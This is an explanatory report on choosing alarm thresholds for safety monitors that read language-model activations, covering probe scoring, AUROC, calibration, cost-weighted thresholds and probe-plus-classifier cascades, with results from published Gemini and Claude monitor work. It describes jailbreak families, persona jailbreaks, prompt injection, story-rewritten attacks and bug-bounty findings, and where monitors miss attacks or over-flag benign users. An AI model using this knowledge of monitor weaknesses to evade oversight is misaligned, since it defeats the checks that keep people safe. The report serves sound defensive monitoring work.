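# Setting alarm thresholds for safety monitors that read a language model's activations

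## How activation monitors score a conversation, and what a threshold decides

An activation monitor is a safety check that reads a language model's internal computations during a conversation. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. The monitor turns some of those numbers into a score and acts when the score rises above a fixed value, the threshold. This takes little extra computation because the model computes the numbers anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Google runs monitors of this kind in its Gemini models, according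 to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

A low threshold makes the monitor over-trigger and interrupt people who mean no harm, while a high one makes it under-trigger and miss dangerous use. People who write to a model in grief, fear or crisis may be the most likely to be interrupted wrongly, since their conversations can register as unusual without being dangerous.

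### From activations to a token score

The list of numbers that a layer computes for one token is the token's activation. Write it as a vector h with d entries, where d runs into the thousands. The simplest score is a projection. Choose a direction v, a vector of length 1, and measure how far h extends along it:

projection = ⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

If h and v had three entries instead of thousands, say h = (2, 1, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), their dot product would be 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0.

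To find such a direction, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations over the replies. They then subtracted this average from the models' average activation in their normal role. A high projection on the resulting direction corresponds to the ordinary helpful assistant, and a low one to a model that has slipped into some other persona. In this report a higher score means more suspicion, so the score is the negative of the projection, s = −⟨h, v⟩.

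A linear probe is a small classifier that training fits to labelled activations:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b so that p is near 1 on examples labelled dangerous and near 0 on benign ones. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and preserves order, so p exceeds 0.9 exactly when w·h + b exceeds about 2.2. A linear probe is therefore still a projection, up to scale and offset, but its direction is learned from labelled examples.

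A monitor's score is only as good as the examples it was trained on, so some errors that seem to come from a badly placed threshold actually come from poor training. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Across six open models, standard probes at their default threshold flagged 41–80% of conversations that contained no injection. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data, and changing nothing else, reduced this to 4–27%.

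### From token scores to a conversation score

A probe gives each token a score, but an operator usually wants one score per turn or conversation. The rule for combining the token scores matters more than one might expect.

In 2025 work for the research programme LASR Labs, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations. The probes gave a false alarm on the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit". The sentence has ten tokens if the words and the full stop each count as one token. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, with a spike at "emergency". Suppose also that a dangerous ten-token message scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, with a long raised stretch and no spike.

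The mean and the maximum need no explanation. The moving average updates a running value m at each token, mₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁, starting from zero, and the conversation score is the highest value that m reaches. With α = 0.5, the setting that Kramár and colleagues used, the results are:

| | Mean | Maximum | Peak of moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless message | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Dangerous message | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

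With a threshold of 0.6, neither message triggers the monitor under the mean, both do under the maximum, and only the dangerous one does under the moving average. The same threshold tests whether the text as a whole looks bad under the mean, whether any single token does under the maximum, and whether some short stretch does under the moving average. No threshold on the maximum can catch the dangerous message without also flagging the harmless one, because the harmless message has the higher maximum.

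A conversation's length also affects its score. If the dangerous message sits among 90 dull tokens that each score 0.1, the mean falls to 0.13, below that of the food delivery, while the peak of the moving average stays at 0.66. But every extra token is another chance for a harmless spike, which can raise the peak. Kramár and colleagues measured both effects with a linear probe for cyberattack requests, choosing each threshold by the same rule on validation data. On very long prompts, the mean missed 99.13% of attacks and triggered on 0.5% of benign traffic, while the moving average missed 1.73% and triggered on 13.55%. On harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, the mean triggered on 8.20% and the moving average on 75.41%.

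Several designs try to compromise between the two. Cunningham and colleagues average over windows of 16 tokens during training, so that a single token cannot get a whole exchange flagged. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) averages the eight most suspicious windows, so that several passages have to look suspicious. Combined with a penalty on uneven scores in benign text, this raised detection by 35.55% relative to strong baselines at a false alarm rate of 1%. But McKenzie and colleagues found that the maximum and the highest windowed mean did worse than the plain mean, probably because the stakes of a situation depend on its whole context. No single rule seems best for every kind of danger. A threshold means very little unless it is reported with its combining rule and the length of text it applies to.

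### Raising an alarm or altering the model

Crossing a threshold can trigger very different interventions. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, an alarm from the probe only sends the exchange to a second classifier that uses more compute. When they ran the system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it, while the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. A first-stage threshold can be set low enough to produce many false alarms if a more accurate classifier checks them. If the same threshold had triggered refusals directly, the system would have refused roughly one request in eighteen.

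An alarm threshold differs from an activation cap, although both are numbers on the same scale. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced, keeps a projection within a chosen limit while the model generates text. This changes the reply without alerting anyone. An alarm threshold doesn't change the activations, so an operator can record scores for a month and then count how often any given threshold would have triggered. A cap changes the text and every later activation, so counts made without the cap may not hold once it is running.

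### Error rates, the ROC curve and AUROC

For a score S and a threshold t, two rates describe a monitor's behaviour:

false alarm rate = P(S > t | benign)

detection rate = P(S > t | dangerous)

Each rate is a share of alarm units, which can be tokens, turns, conversations, tasks or users, and a rate for one kind of unit does not apply to another. Neither rate depends on the base rate, the share of all units that are dangerous, but the number of false alarms per true alarm does.

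Lowering the threshold t raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Plotting one against the other for every possible t gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, AUROC, is the usual summary of a monitor's performance. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn dangerous example scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that AUROC does not depend on any particular threshold.

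A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at the false alarm rate it is allowed. Suppose it scores 100 benign conversations, and every dangerous conversation scores between the sixth and seventh highest of them. Each dangerous conversation outscores 94 of the 100 benign ones, so the AUROC is 0.94. If the false alarm rate is limited to 5%, the threshold can go no lower than the sixth-highest benign score, and the monitor misses every dangerous conversation. Raising the limit to 6% allows a threshold just below that score, which catches all of them.

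*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. On Llama-2, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.942 against one family of jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's safety training), but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. When the measured false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose from 11.4% to 100%.

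An operator who chooses a monitor by AUROC can even end up with the wrong one. On Llama-3, the same detector had an average AUROC of 0.962 across twelve attack families, compared with 0.938 for a plain linear probe. But at a 1% false alarm target, the detector caught 17.4% of attacks and the probe caught 41.6%. An operator who can tolerate only rare interruptions needs a monitor that works well at the far left end of the ROC curve, where false alarm rates are low, and AUROC mostly measures performance on the rest of the curve.

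### Two reasons for an unusual score

A benign distressed user is a person who writes about grief, fear, loneliness or crisis without intending to misuse the model. An adversary is a person who tries to get harmful behaviour from the model and may adapt to the monitor. Both can push a score out of its usual range, and the score measures the model's state but not what caused it. On Lu and colleagues' axis, emotional disclosures move the model away from its normal persona, and so do prompts that cast it as another character, which an adversary may use to loosen its refusals.

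Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the operator uses the probe to detect. A message from someone in crisis is a correct detection for a probe trained on high-stakes situations, but a false alarm if the operator uses that probe to detect misuse.

In this example, the scores of ordinary, distressed and adversarial conversations follow bell curves of equal width, centred on 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations respectively. These positions are made up, but the arithmetic is general enough to be useful. Each entry below is the share of conversations that score above the threshold.

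| Threshold | Ordinary | Distressed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 26% | 64% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 14% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms for both distressed and ordinary users, but the monitor also catches fewer of the conversations it is meant to flag. False alarms fall proportionally more for ordinary users. Distressed users set off the monitor about five times as often as ordinary users at the lowest threshold and about eighteen times as often at the highest.

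Real curves are less tidy. An adversary who adapts will try to shift the third curve to the left. The overlap also depends heavily on the choice of benign examples, so a monitor that looks nearly perfect on everyday traffic may do badly on benign conversations that resemble dangerous ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports five probes with AUROC between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad contrast of harmful and harmless prompts. On 70 harmful prompts, each paired with a closely matched harmless one, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, and with the threshold unchanged, the probes blocked between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless prompts.

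### What calibration data can promise

To set a threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, an operator needs a calibration set of benign examples that were not used to train the probe. The operator usually sorts these examples by score and sets the threshold so that the share scoring above it equals the chosen rate.

Whether the rate holds in use depends on how the calibration examples relate to future ones. The standard assumption is that they are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. If 999 calibration scores and one new benign score are exchangeable and have no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the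 1,000 ranks. If the threshold is the 990th-smallest calibration score, the new score exceeds it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%.

The bound is "distribution-free", meaning that it holds whether the scores form a bell curve, two humps or a long tail. It also holds for small samples as well as large ones, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the probe. A probe that produced pure noise would have the same 1% guarantee on false alarms, but would detect only 1% of dangerous conversations.

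The guarantee fails under distribution shift, a difference between the calibration data and the data met in use, because the shift breaks exchangeability. The term is easily misread on this point. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, the layer-by-layer detector's false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. One reason is that some of the detector's stored benign examples came from the same collection, so calibration prompts of that kind scored lower than real traffic and lowered the threshold.

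The shift can also come from the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept the probe, threshold and prompts fixed and replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but benign prompts that scored just under the threshold now score above it.

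There are four competing ways to choose the threshold. The first sets it at a chosen percentile of the scores from ordinary use. The second assigns a weight to each kind of error and picks the threshold with the lowest expected weighted error. The third draws on conformal methods, using a calibration set to find a threshold with a proven bound on the false alarm rate. The fourth accumulates evidence over the turns of a conversation and raises an alarm based on how that evidence develops, rather than on any single score.

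## The first view: set the threshold from ordinary traffic

An operator can set a threshold without any examples of dangerous use by choosing the score that only a small, fixed share of recent traffic exceeds. If that share is 0.1% and 100,000 conversations have been scored, the threshold is the 101st-highest score, and 100 conversations score above it.

There are good, mostly practical reasons to set the threshold this way. Examples of attacks are scarce, and they usually come from paid testers or synthetic data, which may not look much like future attacks. Ordinary traffic is plentiful, and it comes from the people the alarms will interrupt. The calculation requires no estimate of how much harm each error does and no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The operator can also check it by running the monitor silently on live traffic (a shadow deployment) and counting how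 often it would have triggered, which shows how many alarms staff or a second classifier will have to handle.

### A percentile as an activation cap

Lu and colleagues used percentiles to set an activation cap. At each capped layer, their method replaces the activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's ordinary persona from other characters, and τ is the cap. If the projection ⟨h, v⟩ is at least τ, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. If the projection is lower, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. For example, if h = (2, 1, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 2.0. A cap of 1.5 changes nothing, but a cap of 3 changes h to (2.6, 1.8, −1), whose projection is 3.0. Since the suspicion score is the negative of the projection, keeping the projection at or above τ keeps the score at or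 below −τ.

To choose τ, the researchers computed the projections for 912,000 rollouts (generated replies) in which the models answered questions either normally or in character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as caps. They also varied which layers they capped, because capping had useful effects only when it covered several at once. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 out of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 out of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

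They scored each setting on harm and on capability. To test harm, they used 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which assign the model a character likely to go along with a harmful request. To test capability, they used four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions (541 problems), MMLU Pro for general knowledge (1,400), GSM8k for mathematics (1,000) and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence (171). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might damage the model's softer skills. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off, reducing harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss of performance. Some settings slightly improved some benchmark scores.

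This is a strong result for such a simple rule, but many jailbreaks still worked. Without capping, they succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the study's three models, so a 60% reduction leaves more than a quarter of all attempts succeeding. The 60% figure also comes from the same tests used to choose the setting, and a fresh set would probably show a somewhat smaller gain. The study also included replays of several long conversations with the chosen cap. In two of them, a simulated user became isolated and hinted at or expressed suicidal thoughts, and the capped models kept offering support while encouraging contact with other people.

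Lu and colleagues chose the 25th percentile for its balance of safety and capability. They computed it on a pool that mixed role-play with ordinary Assistant replies, so it is not a false alarm rate. They had generated 1,200 replies for each of 275 characters and 1,200 for the ordinary persona, so if the pool kept those proportions, ordinary replies made up less than 1% of it.

Lu and colleagues place the mean Assistant reply at about the 25th percentile, which is also about where the cap is set. If the projections of ordinary replies are roughly symmetric around their mean, about half of those replies fall below the cap and would be altered. This share is inferred from the position of the mean, and nobody has reported it directly. The share of replies with at least one altered token should be higher still, because the cap acts on individual tokens and their projections vary within a reply.

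Taken literally, these numbers mean the cap alters a quarter of the whole pool but half of the ordinary replies, which is odd because role-play should lie further from the Assistant end. Perhaps the percentiles count down from that end, and the cap would then alter about three quarters of the pool. The estimate for ordinary replies is about half either way.

A percentile that suits a mild intervention can't be reused for a severe one. No operator could refuse half of all ordinary replies, but a cap can alter that many because it only moves activations to a value typical for the model, and the benchmarks suggest that this does little damage.

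Later work on capping raises the question of which scores the percentile should come from. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a floor on the cosine between an activation and a direction for coherent English. This cosine is the projection divided by the activation's length. The method records it when the model describes a concept in plain English and when it acts the concept out, then sets the floor midway between the tails of the two distributions. This requires examples of both behaviours, but the floor no longer depends on how much of each is in a pool.

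Lu and colleagues applied their cap to every token. In a small experiment on one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) applied the cap only while the model generated its replies. The replies stayed near the Assistant end of the axis, but the projections of the user's tokens hardly changed. This suggests that the axis tracks something else while the model reads. If so, a percentile taken from replies has no clear meaning for user messages.

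### A refusal budget in production

Cunningham and colleagues applied the same idea to refusals. Their classifiers guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To compare classifiers, they set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and then measured how many attacks each one stopped. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

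The probe does this well partly because of how they trained it. Besides smoothing the scores over 16 tokens, training weights the loss at each position by

weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/T) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ/T)

where z̄ₜ is the smoothed logit, the 16-token average of w·h + b, and T is a temperature, set to 1. Three positions with smoothed logits of −3, 0 and 2 would get weights of about 0.01, 0.12 and 0.88. The labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may open with perfectly harmless text. Under this weighting the probe can give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a benign exchange, nearly all the penalty falls on the highest peak, and in use that is the peak that would cause a false alarm. Attack success was highest when Cunningham and colleagues removed both the smoothing and the weighting. Once deployed, the probe uses a moving average instead of the 16-token window, because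 this requires storing only one number between tokens.

In the production system, the Haiku classifier checks the exchanges that the probe escalates, and the final logit combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The idea of using a probe as a low-compute first stage goes back to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Other companies have adopted similar designs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer.

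In the month-long shadow deployment, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one refusal per 110 escalated exchanges. An escalation threshold can also be set without using traffic. In an earlier cascade, whose first stage was a small language model, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They used the WildChat budget only for the second stage, where an alarm means the system refuses the user.

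Thresholds set on WildChat carried over fairly well to live use. Three earlier systems with a 0.1% budget on WildChat refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of production traffic. All were under budget, though the highest rate was about twice the lowest. The system with the lowest rate may have refused less partly because it is a cascade, which refuses only what both of its stages flag.

A low refusal rate is of little use if attacks get through, so Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to break the system. The attackers could earn up to $35,000 and looked for a single strategy that would work on eight target questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each graded at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. In about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers found one such vulnerability in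 the production system. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the oldest of the four systems in 695,000 attempts.

The improvement is probably real, but the counts are small. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if discoveries were independent. The company had also changed the rewards and half of the questions in between. Bounty programmes can also miss vulnerabilities. Expert attackers outside the programme found strategies that beat the earlier cascade on every question, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

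### What a flag rate leaves open

The 0.05% in production is a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the system flags. A false alarm rate counts only benign traffic. If π is the base rate, the two are related by

flag rate = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × detection rate

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous and the system catches 90% of them. Then a flag rate of 0.05% means a false alarm rate of 0.041%, and only 18% of the flags are correct. If one exchange in 2,000 is dangerous, the same flag rate and detection rate mean a false alarm rate of 0.005%, and 90% of the flags are correct. An operator who sees only the flag rate can't tell these situations apart.

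The formula also provides the best technical argument for this view. The detection rate can't be negative, so the false alarm rate is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − π. When dangerous use is rare, a low flag rate therefore means a low average false alarm rate, and no one has to label any conversations to establish this.

This threshold does not guarantee any particular detection rate. A system that flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random would have the same flag rate. A fixed limit on flags can even force the monitor to miss dangerous exchanges. If 0.2% of exchanges are dangerous and the monitor may flag only 0.1%, it misses at least half of the dangerous ones, however well it ranks them.

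When calibration data are labelled, a developer can tell which flags are false alarms. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a production probe using only benign examples. Their company, Reflection AI, runs the probe on its model Beam to detect cyberattacks in traces, which are full records of an AI agent's work. A language model judge divided each trace into chunks and labelled them, and a trace counted as benign if no chunk was labelled harmful. Scores for benign user requests and benign model output are distributed differently, so the team first chose a separate threshold for each. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount until the probe flagged at most 5% of 3,846 benign validation traces.

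On test traces from the same sources, the probe flagged 5.44% of benign traces and caught 94.1% of harmful ones. With a 1% target, it flagged 0.98% and caught 80.2%. The percentile method thus produced almost exactly the false positive rate the operator chose. However, producing the labels took far more computation than simply counting flags would have.

### Sampling error, and who gets flagged

A threshold set from a sample depends on which conversations happen to be in that sample. At a budget of 0.1%, a handful of the highest-scoring conversations determine the threshold. The table gives the range that contains the true flag rate 95% of the time, assuming that conversations are independent and the threshold is the highest score that leaves 0.1% of the sample above it.

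| Conversations in the sample | Number above the threshold | True flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02–0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05–0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08–0.12% |

An operator who aims for 0.1% using 1,000 conversations could interrupt more than five times as many people as intended. Real samples provide less information than their size suggests because conversations come in clusters. For instance, Alfano and colleagues' 6,282 test traces fell into only 3,619 groups of related conversations. Their 1% threshold was based on 38 flagged traces, which would make the true rate uncertain by about a sixth in either direction even if all the traces were independent. Their published error bars omit this uncertainty because they treat the threshold as fixed.

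More data reduces sampling error but doesn't change how false alarms are distributed among users. When Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their external classifiers to each flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so its false alarms fell more heavily on scientists.

Alfano and colleagues report that, with the threshold fixed at the 5% setting, their probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions, 2.48% of benign traces from a synthetic campaign and 6.93% of benign traces from deployment. It flagged 19.30% of benign traces from Gray Swan, an outside security vendor, with a standard error of 8.57 percentage points.

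Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern with a threshold chosen by weighing errors. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of benign security questions and 11.5% of benign multi-turn conversations about security. The last figure is rough because that test set seems to contain 61 conversations (all the rates they report for it are multiples of 1/61), which would give a 95% range of about 6% to 22%.

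People in distress could be in the same position as the scientists and the security workers, since emotional disclosures move a model away from its ordinary persona. Suppose they account for 1% of all conversations, and a monitor flags one in ten of those conversations and no others. Its overall flag rate is then 0.1%, which exactly meets the budget.

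## The second view: weigh the costs of the two errors

The second view is that the threshold should be calculated from estimates of how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, and of how common dangerous conversations are. Whether the monitor's interruptions are worthwhile depends on both, while setting the threshold from traffic controls only how often they happen.

Suppose a conversation with a certain score has probability p of being dangerous. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN for the cost of a miss (a false negative). If the monitor intervenes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the intervention is a mistake only if the conversation is benign. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Intervening costs less when

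p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should intervene whenever p exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. An operator who follows this rule accepts that nearly all the conversations close to the threshold are harmless.

To find p from a score, the operator needs the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more often that score occurs among dangerous conversations than among benign ones. With a base rate of π, Bayes' theorem gives

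p / (1 − p) = (π / (1 − π)) × L

Combining the two formulas, the monitor should intervene when

L > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_FP / C_FN)

If L rises with the score, a single threshold satisfies this condition. L is also the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold, so the best operating point is where the slope equals the right-hand side.

A probe's output can be mistaken for p. If a well-calibrated probe was trained on equal numbers of dangerous and benign examples, an output of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 in the training data, so L is 19. In traffic where one conversation in 2,000 is dangerous, the same output means that p is about 0.9%.

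### One dangerous conversation in 2,000

With that base rate, two million conversations include 1,000 dangerous ones. If the monitor detects 90% of them, the results at two false alarm rates are:

| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 19,990 | 4% |
| 0.05% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

A monitor may still be useful even if 96% of its alarms are wrong. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, L only has to exceed 1,999/100, or about 20. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% removes about 19,000 false alarms, which together are as bad as 190 misses. The reduction is therefore worthwhile only if the detection rate stays above 71%.

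The cost ratio can change the threshold a lot. The next table uses the invented bell curves from earlier, with ordinary conversations centred on 0 and adversarial ones on 2, and keeps the base rate at one in 2,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 3.65 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 100 | 20 | 2.50 | 0.6% | 31% |
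| 1,000 | 2 | 1.35 | 8.9% | 74% |

### How Google weighted the errors for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues took this approach with the production probes they built for Gemini. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at a layer halfway through the model and score prompts for cyberattack requests. For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on benign look-alikes a weight of 2. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare, that the monitor should almost never trigger on ordinary use, and that an occasional false alarm on a look-alike is acceptable.

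The ordinary prompts came mostly from coding and chat traffic with personal information removed. The training traffic came from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic came from another. None of the validation prompts involved coding and all of the test prompts did, so the test included a deliberate distribution shift.

Security experts collected and labelled the short attacks and the short look-alikes, which include questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The multi-turn conversations are synthetic. The attacks start innocently and escalate, while the look-alikes develop in the same way but never become malicious. To make long prompts, the researchers surrounded a request with code from public repositories. The benign long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers also applied published jailbreaks to the short attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite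 attacks as stories. An automated grader checked that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful answers.

The table below gives the main test results in percent. The first two classifiers are language models that read the prompt and classify it. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The next probe was found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search. The attention probe takes a single weighted average over the whole prompt, and the linear probe takes a plain mean. Each probe is the best of 100 training runs, as measured on validation data.

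| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve probe | Attention probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary, long | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Look-alikes, short | 14.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Look-alikes, multi-turn | 19.7 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
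| **Misses** | | | | | | |
| Attacks, short | 8.6 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Attacks, long | 6.1 | 13.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 87.9 | 99.1 |
| Attacks, multi-turn | 13.5 | 20.9 | 26.3 | 32.1 | 35.9 | 63.3 |
| Published jailbreaks | 8.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 70.5 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 27.6 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| **Weighted error** | 2.04 | 2.21 | 2.64 | 2.53 | 3.53 | 6.18 |

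The weighted errors match a calculation that averages the error rates within each kind of data, multiplies the averages by 50 for ordinary prompts, 2 for look-alikes and 5 for attacks, and divides the sum by 57. The selected probe's average error rates are about 1.0% on ordinary prompts, 9.1% on look-alikes and 16.5% on attacks, which gives a weighted error of 2.6%. The best probes perform almost as well as the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but the error bars are wide and no classifier is best on every kind of data. An attention probe trained on long prompts reached 2.38%, but this training cost 22 times as much.

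Every classifier in the table, including the selected probe, triggers far more often on look-alikes than on ordinary prompts. Judging by the reported rates, the set of short look-alikes contains only about 149 prompts, so the selected probe's trigger rate on them has a 95% range of roughly 4% to 12%.

The look-alikes may have had even less influence on the thresholds than their weight suggests. In their overview of the data, the researchers mark only ordinary short prompts and short attacks for validation. If the look-alikes were not used for validation, their weight of 2 affected how the researchers ranked finished probes but not where they set the thresholds.

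### The base rate hidden in the weights

The weights apply to error rates, so they are not costs per error. The expected cost per conversation is

(1 − π) × C_FP × false alarm rate + π × C_FN × miss rate

Giving the false alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate, as 50 and 5 do, means that (1 − π) × C_FP = 10 × π × C_FN. Rearranged,

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − π) / (10π)

Under this weighting, one miss counts as much as about 200 false alarms if one prompt in 2,000 is an attack. The ratio is about 10 if one prompt in 100 is an attack, and about 1,000 if one in 10,000 is. Weights that seem to favour ordinary users heavily can therefore count a miss as far worse than a false alarm. An operator who copies the weights to another product also adopts a judgement about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, and that judgement depends on how common attacks are there.

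The low weight on look-alikes needs the same correction. If look-alikes are 1% of benign traffic, then with weights of 50 for ordinary prompts and 2 for look-alikes, a false alarm on a look-alike counts about four times as much as one on an ordinary prompt. The two count equally if look-alikes are about 4% of benign traffic, and a look-alike counts for less only above that share. Kramár and colleagues don't report this share, so we can't tell from the weights alone whether they undervalue security workers.

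These weights were a second attempt. The first version gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which at one attack in 2,000 treats a miss as about 40 false alarms. The researchers raised the weight to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. For the selected probe design, the change had these effects:

| Error rate | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.2% | 0.7% |
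| False alarms, short look-alikes | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers may also have selected a different training run under the new weights. Adjusting weights after looking at the results is sensible engineering, but it means the researchers chose them partly because they preferred the resulting error rates, not from a separate estimate of harm.

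### Two thresholds and a second check

An operator who can run a second check has a third option besides intervening and doing nothing. Suppose the check costs c and is always correct. Checking is better than doing nothing when p is above c/C_FN, and better than intervening immediately when p is below 1 − c/C_FP. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss 100 and a check 0.1, the operator should do nothing when p is below 0.1%, intervene immediately when p is above 90%, and check in between.

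This is a version of the reject option, which lets a classifier withhold a decision when its confidence is too low. The statistician C. K. Chow analysed it in 1970. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its primary model acts alone if its best option leads the others by a large enough margin, and otherwise passes the choice to a more cautious model or a person.

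Kramár and colleagues' cascade also has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and blocks those above the upper one, and a Gemini model classifies the rest. Anthropic's cascade instead sends every probe alarm to a second stage. To find the best pair of thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the Gemini model. They then reassign prompts to the probe from the two ends of its score range, at each step choosing the end that adds less error per Gemini call avoided.

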